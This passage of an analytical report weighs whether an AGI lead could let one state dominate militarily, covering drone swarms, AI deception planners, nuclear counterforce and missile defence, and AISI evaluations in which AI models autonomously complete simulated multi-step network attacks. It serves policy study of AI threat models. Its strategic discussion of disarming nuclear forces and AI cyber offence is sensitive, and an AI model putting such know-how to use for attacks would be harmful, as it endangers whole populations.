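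Lanchester's own model partly supports this objection, because it includes only the drones taking part in the battle. An army with a million drones but only 10,000 pilots, each flying one at a time, can have at most 10,000 in the air. A rival with 100,000 drones that need no pilots could launch them all together and outnumber it ten to one. Good software would then be worth more than a much larger stockpile, at least until the other army acquired similar software. But even drones without pilots need people to repair and load them, and Davis points out that at present more drones require more people.

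The Cipher Brief's *America Is Buying an Army It Cannot Command* adds that the United States does not yet have the doctrine to use drones on this scale, even if it builds them.

### Hiding against finding

A force has to find its targets before it can destroy them, so some people expect AI to settle wars by making the battlefield transparent. It could combine satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can. Burdette and colleagues, however, expect AI to help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching, through what they call "fog of war machines".

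These are automated planners of deception, which Edward Geist, one of the seven RAND authors, had proposed years earlier in War on the Rocks. Such a planner might move troops when no satellite is overhead, send false radio traffic and direct swarms of decoys. It might let the enemy see some real units if that would add to the confusion. Geist and his co-author also suggested that an army could add the flaws of AI-generated fakes to its own genuine signals, so that an enemy who had learned to spot fakes would dismiss the real signals.

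Burdette and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why finding targets is hard. Fusing data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This argument is limited because an army hunting for missile launchers may not need a perfect picture. Route planning is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies do it every day because they only need a good answer.

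Their simpler point, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, is more persuasive. If every available sensor gives the same readings for two objects, the AI cannot tell them apart, however much it reasons.

How well AI can pick out real targets depends on the quality of the decoys. In the Second World War, an inflatable tank could fool the Germans. Today, Davis writes, it would also have to give off the right heat and electronic signals and disturb the ground around it. Suppose an army hides ten real air-defence batteries among 190 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart has to hit all 200. If the attacker's AI correctly rejects nine decoys in ten and keeps all the real batteries, only 29 targets remain. A lead in AI could be very valuable here, but its value would fall quickly if the defender improved the decoys.

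*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops already practise changing how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They also learn to feed false data to an opponent's AI and to notice when their own AI is wrong.

### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues expect mission command to survive, rather than give way to a single brilliant AI directing a whole war or to thousands of drones each making their own decisions. They reason that it deals with a shortage of information, which smarter machines would not remove. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI would make both more capable without giving either one the other's knowledge.

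Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, build on the same difference. They want AI to condense reports for commanders and turn commanders' decisions into short, usable guidance for their units. That would work only while messages got through. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. An AGI leader whose best AI ran in a few distant data centres might lose contact with it when the fighting was heaviest, though units with good AI of their own could carry on.

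The US Army's version of mission command also relies on trust and shared understanding between officers, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. It is uncertain whether people could trust an AI subordinate in that way, but some military writers think they will have no choice. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely run the early and most decisive engagements of future wars, and that any state that keeps people involved in each decision will lose. Lacey assumes that AGI will arrive by 2035 at the latest.

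Most of the evidence for this is about speed. Lacey writes that the Pentagon's Maven system made choosing targets five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. But choosing targets is only one stage of an attack. Aircraft still take as long to arrive, and an air force that picks targets fifty times faster will soon run out of bombs.

### Planning further ahead than the enemy

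AI might command better as well as faster. Pruet and colleagues base their argument on the planning horizon, the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge the consequences, given the time, computing power and uncertain information available. Their argument concerns traps, which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly some decisions later. When one side's horizon passes the depth at which traps typically close, that side gains a whole set of options at once.

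Pruet and colleagues add that a trap need not work every time. If it brings a large gain when the enemy falls into it and only a small loss when the enemy doesn't, a side that can see further has good reason to set many of them. AI would make traps easier to design. A rival who knew this might start to suspect traps everywhere and pass up real opportunities, which would also help the leader.

The advantage may require a lot of computing power. If each decision offers ten plausible choices, examining every possibility one decision further ahead takes ten times as much computing power, and two decisions further takes a hundred times as much. Game-playing programs avoid most of this work by judging which possibilities deserve attention, so a leader with better judgement could need much less. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much AI output a country can sustain and how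 quickly it could turn that capacity to military use in an emergency.

War is also less predictable than a board game. If a planner can forecast each step correctly 80 percent of the time, a five-step forecast will be right about 33 percent of the time and a seven-step forecast about 21 percent. Looking further ahead still helps, but less than in chess, where the pieces always move as the rules require.

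Weisiger's argument about the limits of genius applies directly to an AGI commander. An unpredictable opponent is harder to trap, and a trap matters less to an army that can absorb the losses. Weisiger describes how modern armies defend in depth by spreading out under cover, combining different kinds of weapon and giving up ground to gain time. He argues that no attacker, however intelligent, can simply think its way past defenders who have prepared well. An AGI might find the way through such a defence that involves the fewest losses, but it would still suffer some.

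Weisiger also expects the first military AGI to have blind spots. Current AI solves difficult problems but also makes basic mistakes, and an enemy would look hard for those mistakes.

Poker is a useful test of both arguments, because good players bluff and vary their play. In 2017 the AI program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It lost many hands, as Weisiger would expect, but its small advantage added up. The advantage of better judgement might add up in the same way over a long campaign with thousands of small engagements, but luck would matter much more in a war decided by one or two great gambles, like Germany's attack on France in 1940.

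Pruet and colleagues' argument is most convincing for campaigns of movement and supply, where a commander has to choose between routes and cannot easily reverse the choice. Weisiger's applies best to attacks on prepared positions. A state that wanted to use its AGI lead to conquer a strong rival would have to carry out many such attacks.

### If only one side has AGI

Burdette and colleagues assume that neither side has AGI to itself, and their results would change most if one did. A state with sole access to AGI could direct swarms that an enemy's human officers could not follow, and use its own fog-of-war machine while seeing through the enemy's simpler decoys. Several moderate gains could also combine. If the state's drones found targets three times as often, hit them twice as often and were half as easy to destroy, they would have a twelvefold advantage per unit. Under the square law,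 that would make up for being outnumbered about 3.5 to one, but not ten to one.

Weisiger concedes that superhuman speed might remove some of defenders' current advantages, for example by letting swarms overwhelm a local defence before anyone reacted. But a serious rival without AGI would still have good AI, and many of the benefits of speed arrive well before AGI does. Weisiger therefore expects the leader to have a large advantage over a backward army and a smaller one over an advanced army.

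Models cannot measure that gap, because the analyst has to supply the most important number. The 25 in the aircraft example and the twelve above are both assumptions, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a force under AGI command. The equations work equally well with 1,000, which produces a rout, or with two, which lets factories decide the outcome, so researchers could choose a number that confirms what they already believe about decisive superiority.

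The simple models also hold each side's effectiveness constant, although both sides would change their weapons and tactics throughout a long war. The modeled battle ends when one force is gone, and the models do not cover whether the losing government would surrender or turn to nuclear weapons.

Better AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take once the defenders have advanced AI. If so, an AGI lead could help a state a great deal in holding an island or a border, but much less in conquering a rival with good AI of its own.

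## Technical analyses of whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

As long as a rival can retaliate with nuclear missiles, an AGI lead can give a state conventional dominance but not complete domination. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that AGI's effect on deterrence matters more than which country builds AGI first.

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. He said that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which will accept more risk. The example shows that wealth alone does not cancel a nuclear deterrent. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has found a reliable way to disarm North Korea, and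 an AGI leader would be trying to find a reliable way to disarm its nuclear rivals.

In the interview, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear forces, disable the systems through which its government would order a counterattack, or shoot down the missiles it fired. A real attack would probably combine them. Outside analysts can judge the chances of success only roughly, because governments keep secret how well they can find each other's weapons.

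### Destroying every weapon

According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026), the United States deploys about 1,800 nuclear warheads. Russia's arsenal is similar in size, and China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024. All three keep some missiles in silos and others on submarines. Russia and China also carry some on large trucks.

Silos are the easiest to find because they never move, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Planners usually assign two warheads to each silo, and China is building hundreds of silos. If it had 300, an attack on them alone would take 600 warheads, a third of those the United States deploys. China might also launch its missiles as soon as its sensors detected the attack, in which case the American warheads would hit empty silos.

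Pimpale expects AI to make missiles more accurate, so they could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a successful strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a government more willing to order it. That estimate excludes deaths from retaliation if the strike failed.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and listening stations probably collect more data than human analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, providing many pictures that could be used to train an AI to recognise them. In most unclassified models, the attacker finds a launcher's rough location and destroys the whole area with nuclear warheads. If AI could locate launchers more precisely, the attacker would have less area to destroy and would need far fewer warheads.

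The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis it could attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that most of these measures don't require technology as good as the attacker's. A country with mediocre AI can still build convincing dummy launchers, at least until the attacker learns to recognise them.

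However, cheap hiding places protect mobile launchers only if the launchers leave their garrisons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an earlier and longer version of his argument, Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port. An attacker that achieved complete surprise would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but it would also have to hit everything else before the defender could launch. This is his most plausible scenario, and it depends on the defender staying at low alert. A suspicious government could send more launchers and submarines out on patrol without needing any new technology.

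Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater. Only low-frequency sounds travel far through it, and the ocean distorts them. Merchant shipping keeps adding background noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other.

AI might locate submarines by combining faint clues from sensors such as sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites that look for surface wakes. Pimpale proposes adding laser satellites, which he says could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after it was detected. Today's drones cannot stay out for long and have trouble communicating secretly. An attacker would also need some drones in waters near Russia and China, where those countries' submarines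 usually operate and their navies could interfere.

A navy can also fake a submarine by playing recordings of one through an underwater loudspeaker. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, suggests that AI could improve such decoys, with fleets of underwater drones that change their signatures to mimic missile submarines.

Experts disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear weapons, said he was "profoundly worried" and that the United States could not count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. He argued that AI can pick out much weaker signals from noise. Pranay Vaddi, who used to run arms control policy at the White House, did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent. Neither offered a calculation of how often any signal would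 reach a sensor. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

### Disabling command and communications

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. According to Lalwani, the American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites that watch for launches, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. AI could help an attacker track the mobile command centres. It could do little about bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

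Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route of attack and the hardest to assess. AI might find flaws that let an attacker blind early-warning systems or block orders. But nuclear powers guard these networks more carefully than almost any others, run several in parallel with different software, and will use their own AI to look for flaws. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

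Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. Their basic technology dates from the 1940s and 1950s. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed.

Interrupting those orders would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes very fast AI progress seriously, estimates the delay at minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to hunt for launchers it had missed.

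Governments prepared for the loss of their capitals long ago. Every British missile submarine carries in its safe a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, and no AI could intercept that order because it is already on board. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, and Russia reportedly still has it.

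### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence would give the attacker some room for error. A long-range missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defending side has to detect it, predict its path and hit it with an interceptor, while decoys imitate the warhead's heat and radar signature. AI could improve the predictions, help identify decoys and perhaps lead to lighter, more agile interceptors. But to learn what a rival's decoys look like, an AI needs data from the rival's missile tests, which the rival can hide or falsify.

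According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at every incoming warhead and the interceptors failed independently, each warhead would have about a 4 percent chance of getting through. The 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all.

President Trump's Golden Dome plan would add interceptors in space. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly like the one he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration's figure of about $185 billion seems to cover a shorter period and may leave out some systems.

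TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that most of the money in the budget office's design would go to 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. They would have to strike while a missile's engines were still burning, within three to five minutes of launch. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only about 20 would be close enough at any moment, which allows two shots at each of ten missiles. Drag from the thin air at that height would also limit each satellite to about five years, so the United States would need some 30,000 of them over two decades.

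The budget office concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm this system by firing many of their existing missiles at once from a small area. They also have other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which space interceptors could not stop. Acton and Panda expect China and Russia to build up their forces well before Golden Dome meaningfully weakens either arsenal.

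### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost rather than physics, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

He explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. Suppose a rival can build another nuclear missile for $1 million and the leader needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The leader must spend $10 for every $1 the rival spends, so the rival can win by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the leader spends only ten cents per dollar, and each missile the rival adds leaves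 the rival worse off.

Pimpale invented these prices to illustrate the idea, and the result depends on how many interceptors each missile requires and how much the prices change. Acton and Panda point out that the United States has needed several interceptors to be sure of stopping one warhead. The first two rows of the table use Pimpale's prices, and the others show the result if the leader fires four interceptors at each missile or if the prices change by different amounts.

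| Rival's missile | Leader's interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Leader's cost for each dollar the rival spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | 1 | $10.00 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 4 | $0.40 |
| $1 million | $1 million | 4 | $4.00 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 4 | $2.00 |

The fourth row uses the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts, and the rival still comes out ahead. In the last row, the rival also cuts its own costs.

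Stopping a missile from orbit would cost far more than the price of one interceptor, because the budget office's design needs 780 interceptors for each missile that it can engage at once. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, the defender would spend $78 million for every extra missile the rival can launch at the same time from the same region. The true ratio would be less lopsided than $78 million to $1 million, since real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million and faster interceptors could each cover a larger area.

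Pimpale's argument is stronger on total cost. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space, enough to defend against roughly 128 missiles at once by the budget office's ratio. At the office's price of $22 million each, replacing a fifth of them every year would cost $440 billion a year. A tenfold saving would cut this to $44 billion, which a superpower could afford. Launches make up less than 5 percent of the office's cost estimate, so most of the money would go on designing and building the satellites, where Pimpale expects AI to save most. The leader might therefore be able to afford a defence against 128 surviving missiles, but it would still lose if the rival kept adding missiles.

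### Testing the savings

Pimpale supports the tenfold saving with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Both consist largely of work done at computers. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the products, which includes physical labour and materials as well as engineering.

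If AI did all the research and administration for free, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of making and launching things by 68 to 80 percent, and the hundredfold reduction in Pimpale's interceptor example would require cutting it by about 97 or 98 percent.

Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that suppliers' prices also consist mostly of the cost of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest covers design and testing, spread over a small number of sales. Military products have further costs for paperwork and staff with security clearances. A tenfold saving is therefore possible for some equipment, especially if the leader orders tens of thousands of identical satellites. But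 part of the cost of testing comes from shaking, heating and freezing real hardware, and AI would not eliminate that cost.

His assumption that the rival's costs stay the same is harder to defend. In the longer version of his argument, the United States and China both use AI agents throughout their defence industries, and one is merely ahead of the other. The trailing country's missiles would then also become cheaper, though later or by less.

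Pimpale expects the rival to consider building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI or seeking a treaty. He thinks a buildup would cost too much, sabotage would work only if it came early, and the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty. He estimates that the leader would be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

Five years is long enough for a large build-up. China about tripled its arsenal between 2019 and 2024, from just over 200 warheads, before anyone had AGI. More silos would only give the leader more fixed targets, but more submarines on patrol and more launchers on the road would give it more targets to find. Pimpale also admits that maintaining the ability to retaliate is usually easier than maintaining a defence.

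The leader could try to hide what it was doing. Pimpale suggests that it might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, though a single spy could expose the plan. Winter-Levy argues that rivals would notice an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile shield and have years to respond, but might not notice if AI made the leader much better at interpreting data it already collected. This kind of advance is the most likely to surprise a rival, but it would not provide interceptors or more accurate missiles.

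### Ten hidden launchers

A disarming strike requires many separate successes. Suppose a rival has ten hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

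Destroying every launcher becomes much harder as their number grows. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would miss at least one 63 percent of the time.

Missile defence greatly improves the leader's odds when few of the other side's weapons survive. If each of the ten launchers carries one warhead and the leader's defences stop 90 percent of the warheads that reach them, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 40 percent to about 5 percent. The best reason to take combined attacks seriously is that no single part has to be perfect.

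Submarines make nuclear retaliation hard to prevent. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If it survived and fired them all, defences that stopped 90 percent would let about 20 through. Defences that stopped 99 percent would still let through about two on average, and would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping every one.

### When failures have a common cause

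The launchers may not survive or perish independently. All ten might escape for the same reason, such as the rival having discovered how the leader's AI recognised them. In the extreme case, the tracking system has a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of failing completely. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 40 percent to 5 percent.

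A common cause of failure sounds better for the attacker, but it means that all ten launchers survive when the strike fails. With independent failures, three or more would survive only about 1 percent of the time. A president who could tolerate losing one city might prefer independent failures, while one who could tolerate no losses would prefer a common cause.

A forecast is also less reliable if a single cause could make every attack fail. Suppose the AI estimates a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, but only if the rival has no secret countermeasure that defeats the whole system. A one in ten chance that the rival has one lowers the chance of destroying all ten launchers from about 90 percent to 81 percent. More computing power would not necessarily improve the second figure, because it depends on what the rival has kept secret.

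Armed forces ordinarily reduce such doubts by practising. They can practise parts of a disarming strike, such as following submarines in peacetime, but not the whole strike, because firing at even one real launcher would start the war. Hackers could test malicious software on a copy of the rival's network, but the copy would be only as good as their knowledge of the original. An AI's record of finding past targets would also be weak evidence of whether it could find targets that a rival had hidden specially for a crisis.

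### How sure a president would have to be

Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and risk the country's cities on it being right. There is no agreed level of confidence that would justify that risk.

Strategists disagree about how useful it would be to destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's warheads would achieve little, since China, for example, would still have about 60 of its present arsenal left. The United States has long planned for "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Acton and Panda decline to settle the argument because there is little evidence, as nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for more than eighty years.

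The answer also depends on what a president expects to happen without a strike. A president who believed a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might accept odds that would otherwise seem unacceptable. Winter-Levy thinks most would hesitate, because they have a clear idea of nuclear war and only a vague one of living under another country's AGI. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments, and those already at war, to tolerate more losses.

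Pimpale also suggests that the leader might never have to attack, because it could reveal its capabilities and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. This works only if the rival shares the leader's confidence, and a government that thinks even two of its submarines would survive has good reason to refuse to yield.

### The Cold War hunt for Soviet submarines

Some nuclear deterrents in the past were weaker than they looked. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, find that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War than most analysts have believed. The US Navy was best at tracking submarines from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

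American submarines followed Soviet missile submarines. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed one during a 77-day patrol, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet crew never noticed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*. Land-based missiles also looked vulnerable for a time. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

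Moscow learned from American traitors that its submarines were being trailed. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* describes how it had also acquired missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet ports or nearby Arctic waters, so its submarines no longer had to pass the American listening posts. By the mid-1980s, Moscow was also deploying much quieter submarines.

These events suggest that temporary windows of vulnerability can open, and that the vulnerable side may not know about them for years. A review of Long and Green's work in ISSF, a forum on international security, draws a stronger conclusion from the events, that poor intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike. Winter-Levy reads the same history more cautiously, arguing that the Americans were very good but never good enough to be sure of destroying every submarine.

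The US Navy also overestimated its advantage in submarine warfare. A senior intelligence official quoted in *USS Nautilus* said that the Navy had expected to win a submarine war "easily, overwhelmingly". Secret sources obtained in the late 1970s then showed that it would lose more submarines than expected, and it had to rewrite its war plan. The Navy made this mistake despite decades of practice, which suggests that anyone relying on an untested AI could also misjudge their advantage.

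Even an unused advantage may have had political effects. Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, who directed American naval intelligence in 1978, believed that Moscow chose to end the Cold War partly because it discovered that its submarines were vulnerable. But Shapiro had reason to think well of the programme, and the Soviet Union had many other troubles that could also explain the decision.

### If AI outruns the countermeasures

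People who expect very fast AI progress can fairly answer most of this evidence by pointing out that past advances came slowly enough for the weaker side to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States having fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines. An AI that did decades of military research in a few years might create a similar gap. Decoys and extra patrols would then only give the weaker side more time, which it could not use to develop anything better without strong AI of its own.

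The essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will weaken unless China or someone else supplies it with models and chips. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, according to the essay.

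Even against Russia, the essay emphasizes economic exhaustion and a series of small demands more than a sudden strike. This makes its argument more plausible but changes the claim, because wearing down a rival could take decades and the leader would have to stay ahead throughout.

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a dangerous period begins. Even if AI progresses quickly, the leader would need time to build and test its weapons. Threatened states can adapt quickly when the response is simple. Sending another submarine to sea, for example, may take days or weeks if one is ready. A leader far enough ahead might eventually defeat all such simple measures, but it would have to be sure that it had done so before it could act.

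Rehman adds that neither side may know how large the gap is at any moment. This uncertainty could make the leading side more cautious, but it could also frighten the lagging side.

### Dangerous ways to preserve a deterrent

A frightened government might protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the United States, where, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. An attacker might therefore hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person. The United States could remove that weakness by letting more people order a launch, but this would also increase the risk that someone orders one by mistake.

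Goldstein and Salib think some states might go further and set their weapons to launch automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to stop them. A weaker state might even threaten to set off a large stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent, and bring on a nuclear winter that would harm everyone.

Some governments have already moved toward automated retaliation. In 2022 North Korea said that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Russia has an automated system because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out the order. China and the United States said in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but these were short statements rather than a treaty, and a country that feared a disarming strike might abandon its promise.

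Less dramatic measures also carry risks. Launchers crash more often when they drive faster, and submarines are harder to call back when they send fewer messages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that states might feel they had to use their weapons before an AI found and destroyed them. One participant observed that slow decisions have helped calm crises by giving diplomats time to talk.

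Rivals could go on higher alert long before anyone had a working first-strike capability. A half-built system could therefore make the leader less safe, since it would not yet protect the leader against them.

### What the leader could still win

Goldstein and Salib expect that if deterrence holds, an AGI leader would do well in wars that do not threaten a nuclear power's survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not endanger the United States enough to make a nuclear threat credible. By convention, nuclear powers fight such wars through proxies and without nuclear weapons, so the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win. An AGI leader could therefore start or join more such wars.

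They apply this to a United States that has lost the AGI race. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose the ability to police the world. For example, it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

Ukraine's experience suggests that nuclear threats may protect even less than that. Acton and Panda point out that, despite Russian nuclear threats, Ukraine has kept trying to recover the provinces Russia annexed and has seized some land inside Russia. A state with dominant conventional forces might therefore be able to take disputed territory from a nuclear power itself, not only from its friends.

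An AGI leader that picked proxy fights with a rival would be taking a serious risk, because nobody knows in advance what would make the rival escalate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that the decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics or a political leader's sense of honour, so a government might tolerate large losses and then react violently to a small one. Goldstein and Salib write that the AGI leader could pick proxy fights "with impunity", which is too strong. Each fight would carry some chance of escalation, so the overall risk would grow with the number of fights.

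American allies would be in an especially difficult position if China took the lead in AGI. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty countries and has long relied on conventional forces to make that promise believable. If those forces could no longer win in the western Pacific, Washington could protect an ally there only by threatening a nuclear war that might destroy American cities. Acton and Panda report that allies already doubt the United States would fight such a war for them, and that some might respond by building their own nuclear weapons.

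## Controlled tests of AI cyberattack and the wartime record

A leader that could not safely invade a nuclear power might still try to cripple it by attacking its computers. Cyberattack avoids most of the delays that slow other weapons because it needs no factories or test ranges, and an AI that finds a way into a network can use it the same day. Even Weisiger, who doubts most claims about AGI in war, thinks cyberattack is where AGI could most plausibly do much better than people.

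### A "splendid first cyber strike"

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee the strongest version of the cyber claim. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), warned that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it allowed "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike." Cold War strategists had used "splendid first strike" for a disarming nuclear attack. Mitre also asked the senators what they would do if a company could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent. He did not estimate how likely these possibilities were.

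His claim covers only retaliation in kind, so a rival's nuclear weapons would remain a separate obstacle.

For a strike like this to work, the attacker would have to be inside many separate networks at the same time, including those of power companies, telephone operators, banks, military headquarters and the enemy's cyber units. These organisations run different software and guard it in different ways. The damage would also have to last, because a country that gets its electricity back within hours can still fight. The attacker would therefore need to ruin the backups too, and somehow stop engineers from rebuilding systems or running them by hand.

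Preventing retaliation may be the hardest part. Hackers need only a few working computers and a connection, and some could be in another country. They may also have prepared their response in advance. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a CNAS report, cites an American intelligence assessment that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves inside US infrastructure networks to be ready for disruptive attacks in a major crisis. To strike first without suffering a cyberattack in return, the United States would have to find and remove all these footholds without alarming China.

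### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has produced some of the best controlled evidence on the first requirement, getting into networks. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could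 barely complete beginners' exercises.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model soon completed both ranges.

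Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in for models to find. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used.

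| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

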